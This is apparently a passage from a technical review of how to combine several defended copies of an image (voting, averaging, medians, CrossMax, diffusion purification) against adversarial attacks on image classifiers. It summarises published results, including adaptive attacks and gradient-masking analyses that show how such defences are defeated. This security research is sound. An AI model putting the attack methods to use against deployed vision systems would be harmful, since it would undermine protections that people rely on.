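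Their defence compares each network's output on the image with its output on a transformed copy. A large difference suggests an attack, and the system raises an alarm if two of the three networks show one. This worked well against ordinary attacks. Nesti and colleagues then designed attacks to survive shifting, blurring and added noise, and detection got worse for all ten transformations they tested, including the seven that the attacks were not designed to survive. With some transformations, the detector did worse than chance. Noise worked best, but a detector using it had to flag about half of all clean images to catch every attacked one.

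The attacks also got past two published defences based on JPEG compression and wavelet denoising. Nesti and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that an attack's robustness to one transformation carries over to others, much as attacks carry over between networks. If a defender adds a copy made with a new transformation, the attack may therefore already survive it.

As a remedy, they computed a secret, fixed pattern that the system adds to every incoming image. This made the attacks sensitive to transformations again, and an attacker who built a similar pattern from different data could not bypass the defense. The protection works only if the attacker never learns the pattern or the data used to compute it. The pattern also slightly weakened detection of ordinary attacks.

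### Different purifiers, similar weaknesses

The networks in these tests are all from before 2022. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant recent evidence in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, as in a parallel defence with several kinds of purification. The purifiers included simple smoothing filters, JPEG compression and five methods based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then generate a cleaned version.

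The attacker knew the classifier and designed the alterations using either DDIM, a lightweight diffusion purifier outside the eight tested, or a plain averaging filter, which is one of the eight. The averaging filter's 100.0 in the last column comes from an attack designed against that same filter. In every other case, the attacker had no access to the purifier under test. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 4/255. Each figure in the table is the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

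| Purifier under test | Attack that ignores purification | Attack designed with DDIM | Attack designed with the averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
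| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The average for DDIM is 79.5% over the eight purifiers. Wang and colleagues also include the classifier without a purifier, which raises the average to 80.4%. They tested no fusion rule, but their figures limit what a vote could achieve. If a system classified one copy from each purifier, it would get an average of 6.4 of the eight copies wrong. At least five copies would then be wrong on at least 59% of the images, however the failures are distributed. ContrastDiff alone failed on 58%, so adding the other seven purifiers could help only if the wrong copies split their votes among different labels.

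The attack designed with the averaging filter would leave only 3.2 of the eight copies misclassified on average, because it rarely survives the stronger diffusion purifiers. As with He and colleagues' detectors, an attack that beats a strong defence usually beats the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The stronger purifiers can therefore outvote the weaker ones that a weak attack defeats, but against a strong attack the weaker purifiers mostly add votes for the wrong label.

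Every system in the test uses the same classifier, but Wang and colleagues argue that this alone does not explain why the attacks carry over. If it did, attacks designed with the averaging filter would carry over just as well, and they do not. The purifiers themselves must have something in common, and in a separate measurement they all left overlapping parts of the image sensitive to small changes.

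Changing the classifier reduced shared failures much more. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of six methods designed to transfer between networks reached 14.3%. Among four adversarially trained networks, a standard attack succeeded on 14% to 42% of images against the network it targeted and on an average of 5.8% against the others. The comparison with purifiers is not exact, because the attacks on purifiers ran for longer. The attacker also had access to only one network, whereas Nesti and colleagues had access to all three of theirs and could fool them together.

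## Is it better to vote or to average the class scores?

Neither voting nor averaging is better in every test. Majority vote has done better when one member of a group was confidently wrong and the attacker targeted the combined output. Averaging has done better when the attack left many outputs only slightly wrong, and it was usually a little ahead on the stickered road signs. Most direct comparisons combine results from separate networks, photographs of different objects, or other sources rather than defended copies of one image, so they provide only limited evidence for this case.

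### A vote among three networks

The best evidence for voting comes from three networks that Devvrit and colleagues combined on CIFAR-10. One was trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the other two with refinements of it, TRADES and MART. A majority vote gave the group a robust accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 54.86% for the best single network. Summing the logits gave only 51.9%, which is worse than using that network alone.

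The two rules faced different attacks, which may not have been equally strong. Most attacks calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the output, then use that slope to alter the image. Summed logits change smoothly with the pixels, so a standard attack can target them directly. A vote count doesn't change until some network's label flips, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An attack that relies on the slope may therefore fail even on an image that is easy to get misclassified.

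Earlier researchers got around this by attacking the summed logits, hoping the vote would fail too. Tramèr and colleagues broke one voting defence this way. But a strong version of this attack left the robust accuracy of Devvrit and colleagues' vote at 65.22%. Devvrit and colleagues then developed attacks specifically for votes. The most effective one concentrates on whichever network is closest to switching from the correct label to a wrong one. It reduced robust accuracy to 57.32%, so testing with only the older attack would have overestimated it by about eight points.

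The six strongest attacks on the vote gave figures up to eight points apart, which is more than the gap between the two rules, so a better attack on the vote might close part of that gap. The figure for summed logits is less likely to be an overestimate because the attack could use the exact gradient.

The result also depends on which networks are in the group. The table compares robust accuracy for three kinds of group.

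| Networks | Summed logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained with TRADES | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| One each of ordinary training, TRADES and MART | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Best group found among five similarly robust methods | 57.9% | 59.2% |

With three TRADES networks, summing the class scores beat voting by 1.5 points. Replacing two of them with differently trained networks, one clearly weaker, lowered robust accuracy under summing but raised it under voting. The weak network could dominate the sum but had only one vote, and its mistakes differed from the others'. In the last row, where no network was much weaker than the rest, voting beat summing by only 1.3 points.

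Defended copies that go through one network probably resemble the first row most. Devvrit and colleagues measured the similarity of attacks on two networks by the cosine of the angle between the alterations, which is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine averaged 0.485 for two TRADES networks and 0.2 for a TRADES network and an ordinary adversarially trained one. Attacks on copies that go through the same network are likely to be at least as similar as attacks on two TRADES networks, unless the defences change the image drastically. Voting's advantage in the second row may therefore not apply to defended copies.

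### Averaging over flips and crops

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) ran several copies of one image through a single network and averaged the results, which is much closer to a parallel defence. The copies are the original, its mirror image, and crops shifted by up to four pixels, with or without mirroring. They picked the crops at random once and then kept them fixed. Their code averages the network's direct outputs, which are normally logits.

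They tested the method with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four. On CIFAR-10, under the 8/255 limit, averaging raised the robust accuracy of all seven defended networks tested by 1.26 to 2.74 points, with a mean of 2.04. The most robust network went from 63.29% to 64.55%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255, one defended network rose from 4.23% to 6.44%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. An undefended network gained far more, from 16.18% to 29.81%, but only against a much weaker attack with a limit of 2/255.

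These networks date from 2021 or earlier, and the most robust single network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scores well above all of them, at 75.28%. The gains are also small, but they are more credible than most in this field. Because the copies are fixed and the whole calculation is smooth, an attacker can compute the exact gradient through every copy and the average without having to guess any random choices.

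Pérez and colleagues also checked whether the attack was failing for technical reasons. Doubling the number of attack steps from 50 to 100 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the attack had nearly converged by 50 steps. Raising the limit to 64/255 lowered robust accuracy to 0.01%, as expected of a working attack.

They reported the best set of copies for each network, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a defender should expect. For a TRADES network, they published results for all 13 sets they tried. Every set helped, but the average gain was about 1.4 points, compared with 2.38 for the best. Most of the gain came from the mirror image, which added 1.70 points by itself. One to four crops without mirroring added between 0.23 and 0.52 points.

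Averaging helped only when the network had seen the same kinds of copy in training. Adding a blurred copy lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points. When a TRADES network was trained without crops, adding them at test time lowered its robust accuracy from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%. An equal-weight average counts a badly classified copy as much as any other. *Minority Reports Defense* found the same problem with masked copies.

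Pérez and colleagues did not compare averaging with voting. Their simplest version, the original plus its mirror image, would not work with a vote, because two copies tie whenever they disagree. They combined the two rules in one test, by adding their copies to randomised smoothing. The system averages the scores over the flips and crops of each noisy image to get one label, then counts the labels across noisy images. At the highest noise level they tried, this increased the average certified radius by about 10%.

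### A label that no copy predicts

Averaging can return a class that did not have the highest score on any copy. Suppose two copies of a stop sign both give "stop" a logit of 3. The first gives "yield" 4 and "speed limit" 0, and the second gives "yield" 0 and "speed limit" 4. Both copies are misclassified, so "stop" gets no votes. The averages are 3 for "stop" and 2 for each of the others, so logit averaging returns "stop".

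*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) states the general principle. If $y$ is the true class and $\bar z_j$ the average logit of class $j$ over $k$ copies, then

$$\max_{j \neq y} \bar z_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq y} z_j^{(\ell)}.$$

The strongest rival's score after averaging is at most the average of the strongest rivals' scores on the separate copies. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The two sides are equal if the same wrong class is the strongest rival on every copy, and averaging then brings no benefit of this kind. An attacker who steers all the copies towards one wrong class causes this.

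The defence in that study adds the same correction to every copy of an image, then averages the copies' logits. Its mean robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 27.88%, compared with 20.63% for an earlier method that also corrects the image. The gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much averaging contributed.

### Several photographs instead of several copies

*Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (Mirnateghi, Shah and Bennamoun, 2021) compares voting and averaging on sets of photographs that share a label. A CIFAR-10 set might contain different fighter planes. Only the sets from ETH-80, a collection of objects photographed from 41 viewpoints, show a single object. The researchers used attacks on a single network to alter 50%, 80% or 100% of the images in a set, each one separately. The attacker did not consider the fusion rule, and the alterations did not have to work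 together, as they must when all the copies come from one image.

This study uses a slightly unusual averaging rule called soft voting. The system averages the class probabilities over the set 50 times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and returns the class with the highest average in any of the 50 runs.

On CIFAR-10, averaging beat majority vote in 34 of 36 tests with attacked images and tied in the other two. The largest gap, 97.9% to 90.5%, came when an attack called DeepFool had altered half of each set. Under the other two attacks, the gap was never much more than two points. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label, so it tends to leave the classifier only slightly wrong. The unaltered half of the set can then outweigh the altered half in an average, as the two confident copies did in case B.

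This cannot be the whole explanation, because on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, averaging led by 10.7 points in one test under an attack that does not stop where the label changes. On the simpler datasets, the two rules were about even. On MNIST, averaging won two tests, majority vote won three, and seven were ties. On ETH-80, the closest of the four datasets to defended copies, each rule won three tests and six were ties. Each set in ETH-80 is worth 1.25 points, so a few sets decided all of these wins.

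Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. Their system finds the 50 photographs most similar to the attacked image in a very large database and combines the classifier's outputs on those, without classifying the attacked image itself. Using three databases, the researchers compared averaging the probabilities with voting, both on clean images and under two kinds of attacks designed without taking the defence into account.

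The choice between voting and averaging made little difference until the researchers weighted the photographs by confidence. With equal weights, voting did better in eight of nine comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point, and averaging won the ninth by 1.4 points. On the database that gave the best results, robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the classifier was 41.8% with voting and 41.5% with averaging.

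### Weighting by confidence

Dubey and colleagues wanted irrelevant photographs to count for less. For each photograph they sorted the class probabilities from largest to smallest, $\hat{s}_1, \hat{s}_2, \dots$, and calculated the weight

$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{21} (\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m)^3.$$

A photograph gets a high weight if its top class is far ahead of the next twenty. With these weights, averaging rose from 41.5% to 46.2% and voting from 41.8% to 43.7%. Averaging was also ahead in all the other tests on the two large databases. On the smallest database, the weights made almost no difference, and voting stayed slightly ahead.

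The same formula could do serious harm if applied to defended copies. In case A, three hesitant copies favour "stop" and two confident, compromised copies favour "speed limit". The formula gives the hesitant copies weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08, and the compromised copies 1.83 each. (With three classes, the sum has only two terms.) A weighted vote would then favour "speed limit" by about 15 to 1, although an unweighted vote returns "stop".

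Unlike defended copies, Dubey and colleagues' photographs are real and unaltered, so an attacker can influence which ones the search finds but not how the classifier responds to each. A defended copy may still contain the attack, which may be causing the high confidence. Even the photograph search was only slightly robust once the attacker knew the method and had the same database.

### Weighting by agreement

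Recent work on CLIP uses agreement among the copies instead. CLIP is a vision-language model that turns an image and a written description of each class into lists of numbers, called features, and picks the class whose features are most similar to the image's. Without a defence, it is very easy to fool. Several defences therefore make random crops and other variations of the image, called views, and combine CLIP's outputs on them.

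Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, score each copy by how closely its features match those of its nearest neighbours among the other copies. If $f_\ell$ is the feature list of copy $\ell$ and $N_\ell$ the set of its $K$ nearest neighbours, the score is

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N_\ell} \cos(f_\ell, f_j).$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the system takes the weighted average of the class probabilities. It also adjusts the text descriptions slightly for each image. Without that adjustment, the weighting raised robust accuracy from 41.3% for a plain average to 44.3% across eight datasets, and from 29.5% to 33.4% across ImageNet and four variants of it. With the adjustment, the weighting added only 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively.

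The attacker in these tests targeted plain CLIP and did not know about the copies or the weights. Sheng and colleagues consider this realistic, because attackers can download CLIP but may not know how it is defended. The attacker could change each pixel only very slightly, apparently by one brightness step out of 255. The average accuracies on the eight datasets are probably a little too high, because each method's accuracy on aircraft photographs is the same with and without the attack, even for undefended CLIP. In a later test by other researchers, undefended CLIP scored 0% on attacked aircraft photographs.

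Favouring copies that resemble one another does not always help. MTA, an earlier method that looks for the densest group of copies, had a robust accuracy of 30.6% on the same eight datasets, more than ten points below the plain average. According to *AGC* (2026), methods like MTA generally assume that the input is clean.

*SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) weights each copy using two scores. *Suitability* is high if the copy's features are close to those of the other copies. *Stability* is high if CLIP's output barely changes when the copy is slightly altered again, for example with blur or noise. The system scales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and mixes them 40 to 60 into a single score $Z_\ell$. Each copy's weight is proportional to $e^{Z_\ell/0.25}$, so the highest-scoring copy can count at most about 55 times as much as the lowest-scoring one.

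With 15 copies plus the original, and an attacker who again targeted plain CLIP, mean robust accuracy over ten datasets was 34.2% for a plain average, 40.4% for R-TPT and 46.8% for SS-TPT. When Kim and Um used only the weighting, robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 45.5%, so the weights account for most of the improvement. Using the most confident copy as the reference when adjusting the text descriptions was the worst of six options. They attribute this to altered copies on which CLIP is overconfident.

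Much of the benefit seems to come from ignoring the original image, which both R-TPT and SS-TPT give a weight close to zero. The attacker designed the alteration for that image. The random variations in the copies partly disrupt the attack, so the copies keep more weight. With only one copy plus the original, a plain average had a robust accuracy of 3.2% and SS-TPT 25.8%. Suitability can't explain that difference, because two inputs are always equally far from each other, so it must come from stability. A defender could get part of the benefit by leaving the original out of the average.

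Adding copies also helps, but the size of the effect varies. In Kim and Um's tests on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, increasing the number of copies from 15 to 63 raised accuracy from 67.9% to 74.8% with plain averaging and from 69.3% to 79.8% with R-TPT. On a dataset of human actions, Sheng and colleagues gained only one point by going from 16 copies to 64. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test on textures in which robustness did not rise steadily with the number of copies.

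### When the attacker knows the weights

Kim and Um also ran an adaptive attack that uses gradients through their entire system, including the scores and weights. The table shows robust accuracy with 15 copies on Caltech101 and on DTD, a dataset of textures.

| Fusion | Caltech101, attack on plain CLIP | Caltech101, adaptive attack | DTD, attack on plain CLIP | DTD, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
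| Plain average | 67.9% | 66.9% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| R-TPT | 69.3% | 66.2% | 27.1% | 18.9% |
| SS-TPT | 81.0% | 69.3% | 34.6% | 22.1% |

Under the adaptive attack, SS-TPT's lead over the plain average shrinks from 13.1 points to 2.4 on Caltech101 and from 8.8 to 2.1 on DTD, and R-TPT falls slightly behind the plain average on both. Kim and Um describe the attack as aimed at SS-TPT's output. If the other two methods were tested on the same altered images rather than on attacks designed against them, their adaptive figures are too high and SS-TPT's real lead is larger than it looks. Either way, SS-TPT's robust accuracy drops by more than eleven points on each dataset when the attacker knows the defence.

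Kim and Um acknowledge that their scores can mislead if several corrupted copies resemble one another and give stable outputs, though they expect this to be rare. It may well rarely happen by chance, but an attacker who knows the weights has good reason to look for alterations that cause it, and He and colleagues had already produced such agreement against feature squeezing.

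## Can a rule that ignores outliers do better?

One or two copies with extreme scores can distort an average. The median stays within the range of the good values as long as fewer than half of the values are bad. Several fusion rules apply this idea to class scores. They work when an attack spoils a minority of the copies, though a plain vote often does just as well. They help much less when an attack reaches every copy, and the most impressive result for such a rule shrank considerably once other researchers tested it with stronger attacks.

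### Medians and trimmed means

The per-class median sorts the probabilities that the $k$ copies give to a class, takes the middle one, and returns the class with the largest result:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{median}} = \arg\max_c \; \operatorname{median}\left(p_c^{(1)}, \dots, p_c^{(k)}\right).$$

With an even number of copies, the median is the average of the two middle values. In case A, where two confident, compromised copies made softmax fusion choose the wrong label, the medians are .50 for stop, .35 for yield and .10 for speed limit, so the median rule chooses the right one. In case B, speed limit has the highest median, .50 to .45, so the rule makes the same mistake as majority vote.

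If an attack changes fewer than half of the copies, each median stays within the range of scores on the unchanged copies. For example, if two of five copies are changed, the median cannot be above every unchanged score, because the median and the two scores above it would then all have to come from changed copies. For the same reason, it cannot be below every unchanged score.

This limits each class's score but doesn't protect the label, because the medians of different classes can come from different copies:

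| Copy | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unchanged | .80 | .15 | .05 |
| 2, unchanged | .40 | .35 | .25 |
| 3, unchanged | .50 | .45 | .05 |
| 4, changed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, changed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | .40 | .45 | .05 |

All three unchanged copies favour stop, so stop wins the majority vote 3 to 2. But the changed copies lower the median score for stop to its lowest value among the unchanged copies and raise the median for yield to its highest, so yield wins under the median rule. The label is certain to survive only if the true class's lowest score on the unchanged copies is above every other class's highest score on them. With two classes and an odd number of copies, the median always agrees with the majority vote, so this problem doesn't arise.

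A trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ highest and $\beta$ lowest scores for each class and averages the other $k - 2\beta$. In case A, dropping one from each end gives .34 for stop and .39 for speed limit. The classification is still wrong because one compromised copy remains in each average. Dropping two from each end leaves only the median. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on how many copies are compromised. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) uses trimming to protect a model that many computers train together. It sets $\beta$ to the number of compromised participants, but a defender facing an unknown sticker has to guess how many copies are compromised.

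The geometric median looks at all classes at once, a difference that *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) also points out. It treats each copy's probabilities $p^{(\ell)}$ as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat{q} = \arg\min_q \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \left\lVert q - p^{(\ell)} \right\rVert_2.$$

The distances are not squared, so a distant point influences the result no more than a near one. In case A, the result is about (.51, .37, .12), close to the outputs of the three good copies. In case B, it is exactly the output that the three wrong copies share.

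*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studies the closest general problem, in which several separate classifiers submit class probabilities. Fewer than half of these outputs may be corrupted, in any way, and the rest are untouched. The paper reports better results from combining a robust average with a trained fusion network than from the trained network alone. Defended copies meet the same condition only if, for more than half of them, the defence completely removes the attack or at least stops it from affecting the classifier's output.

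### Ranks instead of scores

Another way to limit extreme scores is to use only the order of the classes. In a Borda count, each copy gives a class one point for every class ranked below it. With $C$ classes, and $r_c^{(\ell)} = 1$ for the most probable class on copy $\ell$, the total is

$$B_c = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \left(C - r_c^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Two copies that rank the classes in the same order count equally, even if the classifier is much more confident on one of them. However, the influence of a single copy grows with the number of classes, which does not happen under majority vote. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and every unchanged copy ranks "stop" first and "yield" second, which gives "stop" a lead of one point per copy. A changed copy that ranks "yield" first and "stop" last gives "yield" a lead of 999 points, enough to outweigh 998 unchanged copies.

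*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) applied a Borda count to the layers of one network. Each of the last five layers ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes twice, each time using a different part of its response. The Borda count recovered the right label for 48% of images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly until an attack with a limit of 4/255 fooled it. It also mislabelled 12% of clean images that the network had got right. When attacks had no fixed limit on the change and left the network at least 90% confident in the wrong label, the Borda count recovered the right label for 21% of images.

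These results are from an old network. The attacks apparently targeted the network's ordinary output, since the tables include only images that fooled it. The results therefore show how the count performs against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

### CrossMax

The best-known rule of this kind is CrossMax, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Fort and Lakshminarayanan worried that an attacker could target one member of a group and raise its logit for the wrong class until it dominated the average. CrossMax therefore does not let a class's highest score decide its result. The idea is borrowed from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

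Put the logits in a table with one row per classifier output and one column per class. CrossMax subtracts each row's maximum from that row, then each column's maximum from that column, and finally takes the median of each column. For outputs of unequal quality, it takes the $k$-th highest value instead of the median. Here are the steps for three outputs and three classes:

| Output | Logits | After subtracting row maxima | After subtracting column maxima |
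|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2, 1.5 | 0, −1.5, −2 | 0, −1.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 12, 0 | −12, 0, −12 | −12, 0, −10 |

The average logits are 2.5, 5.33 and 0.83, so logit averaging picks class 2 because of the third output. The medians of the last column are 0, −1.5 and −1, so CrossMax picks class 1. Majority vote, softmax fusion and a plain median of the logits would also pick class 1. The example shows how CrossMax avoids the weakness of logit averaging, but gives no reason to prefer CrossMax to simpler rules.

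Writing the rule more compactly makes its behaviour clearer. If $a_c^{(\ell)}$ is the logit of class $c$ on output $\ell$ after subtracting the row's maximum, the final score is

$$s_c = \operatorname{median}_\ell\, a_c^{(\ell)} - \max_\ell\, a_c^{(\ell)}.$$

CrossMax with a median picks the class whose median score is closest to its maximum score. If a class comes first on more than half of the outputs, its median and maximum are both 0, so $s_c$ is 0, the highest possible value. Apart from exact ties, the rule therefore returns the same label as majority vote whenever one class has more than half of the votes. If all the outputs are identical, every class scores 0 and the rule cannot choose.

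Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CrossMax to combine predictions from different layers of a network, or from several networks, rather than from separately classified copies of an image. Their network takes four versions of the image at different resolutions, with added noise and small shifts, stacked into a single input. They had found that an attack on the final layer left most earlier layers still favouring the true class. Separately defended copies are all classified at the final layer, so they don't benefit from this difference between layers.

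In a test with ten separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, taking the median without either subtraction gave a robust accuracy of 4% under a limit of 4/255. Applying both subtractions in the right order raised it to 22%, but applying them in the reverse order lowered it to 0%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's full system combined three networks, each with its own CrossMax over layers. Under the usual limit of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with a little adversarial training. The 78% would beat the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, but it was measured on only 128 images.

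### How the fusion rule hid the weakness

Most attacks follow the gradient, which is the slope of the output. In gradient masking, the gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, even though they exist. The defence then passes standard tests but is still easy to fool.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, looked for this in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system. They first tested whether the original attack was strong enough by retraining the network's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failure to fool the system on an image was weak evidence that no adversarial example existed.

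Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the random noise, which gave the output sharp spikes that misdirected the attack. Averaging over the noise, the principle behind expectation over transformation, removed most of them. The other cause was CrossMax. When they replaced it with a plain average, they could reliably fool the system, and many of the alterations designed for the average also worked against CrossMax. In the first version of their study, these alterations lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.6%, while a similar attack that followed the slope of CrossMax itself left it at 54.0%. The indirect attack's greater success is strong evidence of masking.

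The formula for $s_c$ suggests one reason. Suppose an attacker wants "yield" to win, but it doesn't yet come first on any output. Its score is its median minus its maximum, so one way to raise the score is to *lower* yield on the output where it is strongest, which takes the attack further from winning on that output. The score of a true class that comes first on most outputs stays at exactly 0, so its slope is zero.

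Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered masking and thought it unlikely. When they replaced the final step of CrossMax with an average, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they argued that it would have fallen further if masking were responsible. But both versions kept the random noise, so masking could have inflated both figures. They also found that attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which is common in robust networks. Zhang and colleagues reply that attacks can produce such pictures even when a network isn't robust.

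### A bug and a reply

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from November 2024, reported that their full attack lowered robust accuracy to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures were too low because of a bug. In each round, the attack applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed the limit.

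Fort discovered the bug in December 2024, and Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged it within days. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that the changes could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, which is plainly visible, but that the first round respected the limit. The comparison between CrossMax and a plain average is therefore probably unaffected.

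The corrected version, from February 2025, gives these results for 100 test images under the 8/255 limit:

| Dataset | Standard attack | Adaptive attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

With so few images, the adaptive figures have a sampling error of about three points, far smaller than the drop. The bug therefore exaggerated the result but did not create it. Zhang and colleagues credit Fort with finding the bug. They tested models trained with the published code because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger or adversarially trained ones. As a result, nobody has checked the 78% claim in the same way.

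Fort wrote his note in response to the first version, before the figures were corrected. In his own preliminary test, which stayed within the limit and used predictions from all 54 layers of a larger model, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. Fort concedes "some vulnerability" but considers the remaining robustness meaningful. His figure and the corrected 13.6% come from different models and may both be right, though both are far below the original 48%.

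He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience an altered image of a house that the system classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong labels as the system. If this is common, the 8/255 limit is too large for such small, blurry pictures, and robust accuracy understates how well the system agrees with people. The demonstration can't establish how common it is, because it used only two images and restricted the audience's answers.

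### A geometric median with a certificate

Masking cannot inflate a mathematical guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine five networks and certify the result with randomised smoothing. They compare the geometric median of the networks' class probabilities with an average that weights each network in proportion to its certified accuracy on separate validation images. They recommend the geometric median when the networks are confident and the guarantee only has to cover small changes, and the weighted average for larger changes and less certain predictions. They report the two rules separately and don't describe a system that switches between them.

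The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of alteration, measured as the distance $d$ between the original and the altered image. The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 for the smaller distance and 1.0 for the larger. "Varied" means the networks were trained with different noise levels.

| Training noise | Fusion rule | $d$ up to 0.5 | $d$ up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
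| Single network | none | 37% | 11% |
| Same for all five | majority vote | 44% | 16% |
| Same for all five | weighted average | 47% | 15% |
| Same for all five | geometric median | 51% | 16% |
| Varied | majority vote | 46% | 17% |
| Varied | weighted average | 49% | 20% |
| Varied | geometric median | 45% | 18% |

At the smaller distance, the geometric median does best of the three rules when the networks are trained with identical noise but worst when the noise varies, so its advantage depends on training as well as confidence. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, majority vote has the highest certified accuracy of all the versions at one radius, 37% for distances up to 0.1. Using five networks instead of one makes a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of rule.

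It is also unclear which rule produced the "geometric median" figures. Sadig and colleagues define the geometric median by the distance formula, but when discussing computing requirements they describe averaging log-probabilities. This is the product rule, which a single output can dominate.

The proof applies randomised smoothing to the five networks and their fusion rule as a single classifier, so it would work with any fusion rule. The guarantee therefore does not come from the geometric median's resistance to outliers, even if they used that rule. The certificate covers small changes to the whole image. For $d = 0.5$, this means up to about 2.3 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. The certificate does not give a number of networks that may be wrong.

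### A few bad outputs or all of them

The guarantee for medians requires a limit on the number of bad outputs, but not on how extreme each one is. An attack on the whole image may instead shift every output slightly in the same direction. The median then shifts too, because there are no outliers to ignore.

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test with ten networks, robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit fell to about 0% with both the plain median and the mean. The median resists a few extreme outputs, but that did not help because the attack could affect all ten networks.

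*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found a similar limit when combining 50 predictions from one network with random noise in its layers. The combination was about eight percentage points more accurate than a single noisy prediction under weak attacks but less accurate under strong ones, probably because most of the 50 predictions were then wrong.

A small patch can cause the same problem if the masks hide it in only a few copies. In the stop-sign example for PatchCleanser, a median would have discarded the score of the one correct copy as an outlier.

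## Does voting help when the copies are random clean-ups by a diffusion model?

Voting over random clean-ups protects an image if the attack makes fewer than half of them fail, but makes the result worse if more than half fail. In the most careful test of this method, voting recovered part of the lost accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, but almost none when the attacker made smooth changes spread over many pixels.

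### How a diffusion model makes the copies

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, first mixes the incoming image $x$ with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. The model then removes the noise in small steps, about 100 of them for a CIFAR-10 image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the attack, and the model should restore the picture underneath.

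Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases the object. When they increased the noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Each run draws fresh noise, so the same image gives a different copy every time, and the differences are large. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that fresh noise had about 170 times as much effect on the purified copies as small input changes of the size an attacker might make. They also found that on CIFAR-10, the purified copy was on average more than three times as far from the clean image as the attacked image was, so purification does not simply undo the attacker's change.

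### Luck and majorities

For a given image, the classifier gets each purified copy wrong with the same probability $q$, independently of the other copies. Errors on copies made by fixed masks or filters tend to coincide. With purified copies, the attacker can influence the vote only through $q$, which varies from image to image and rises under a good attack.

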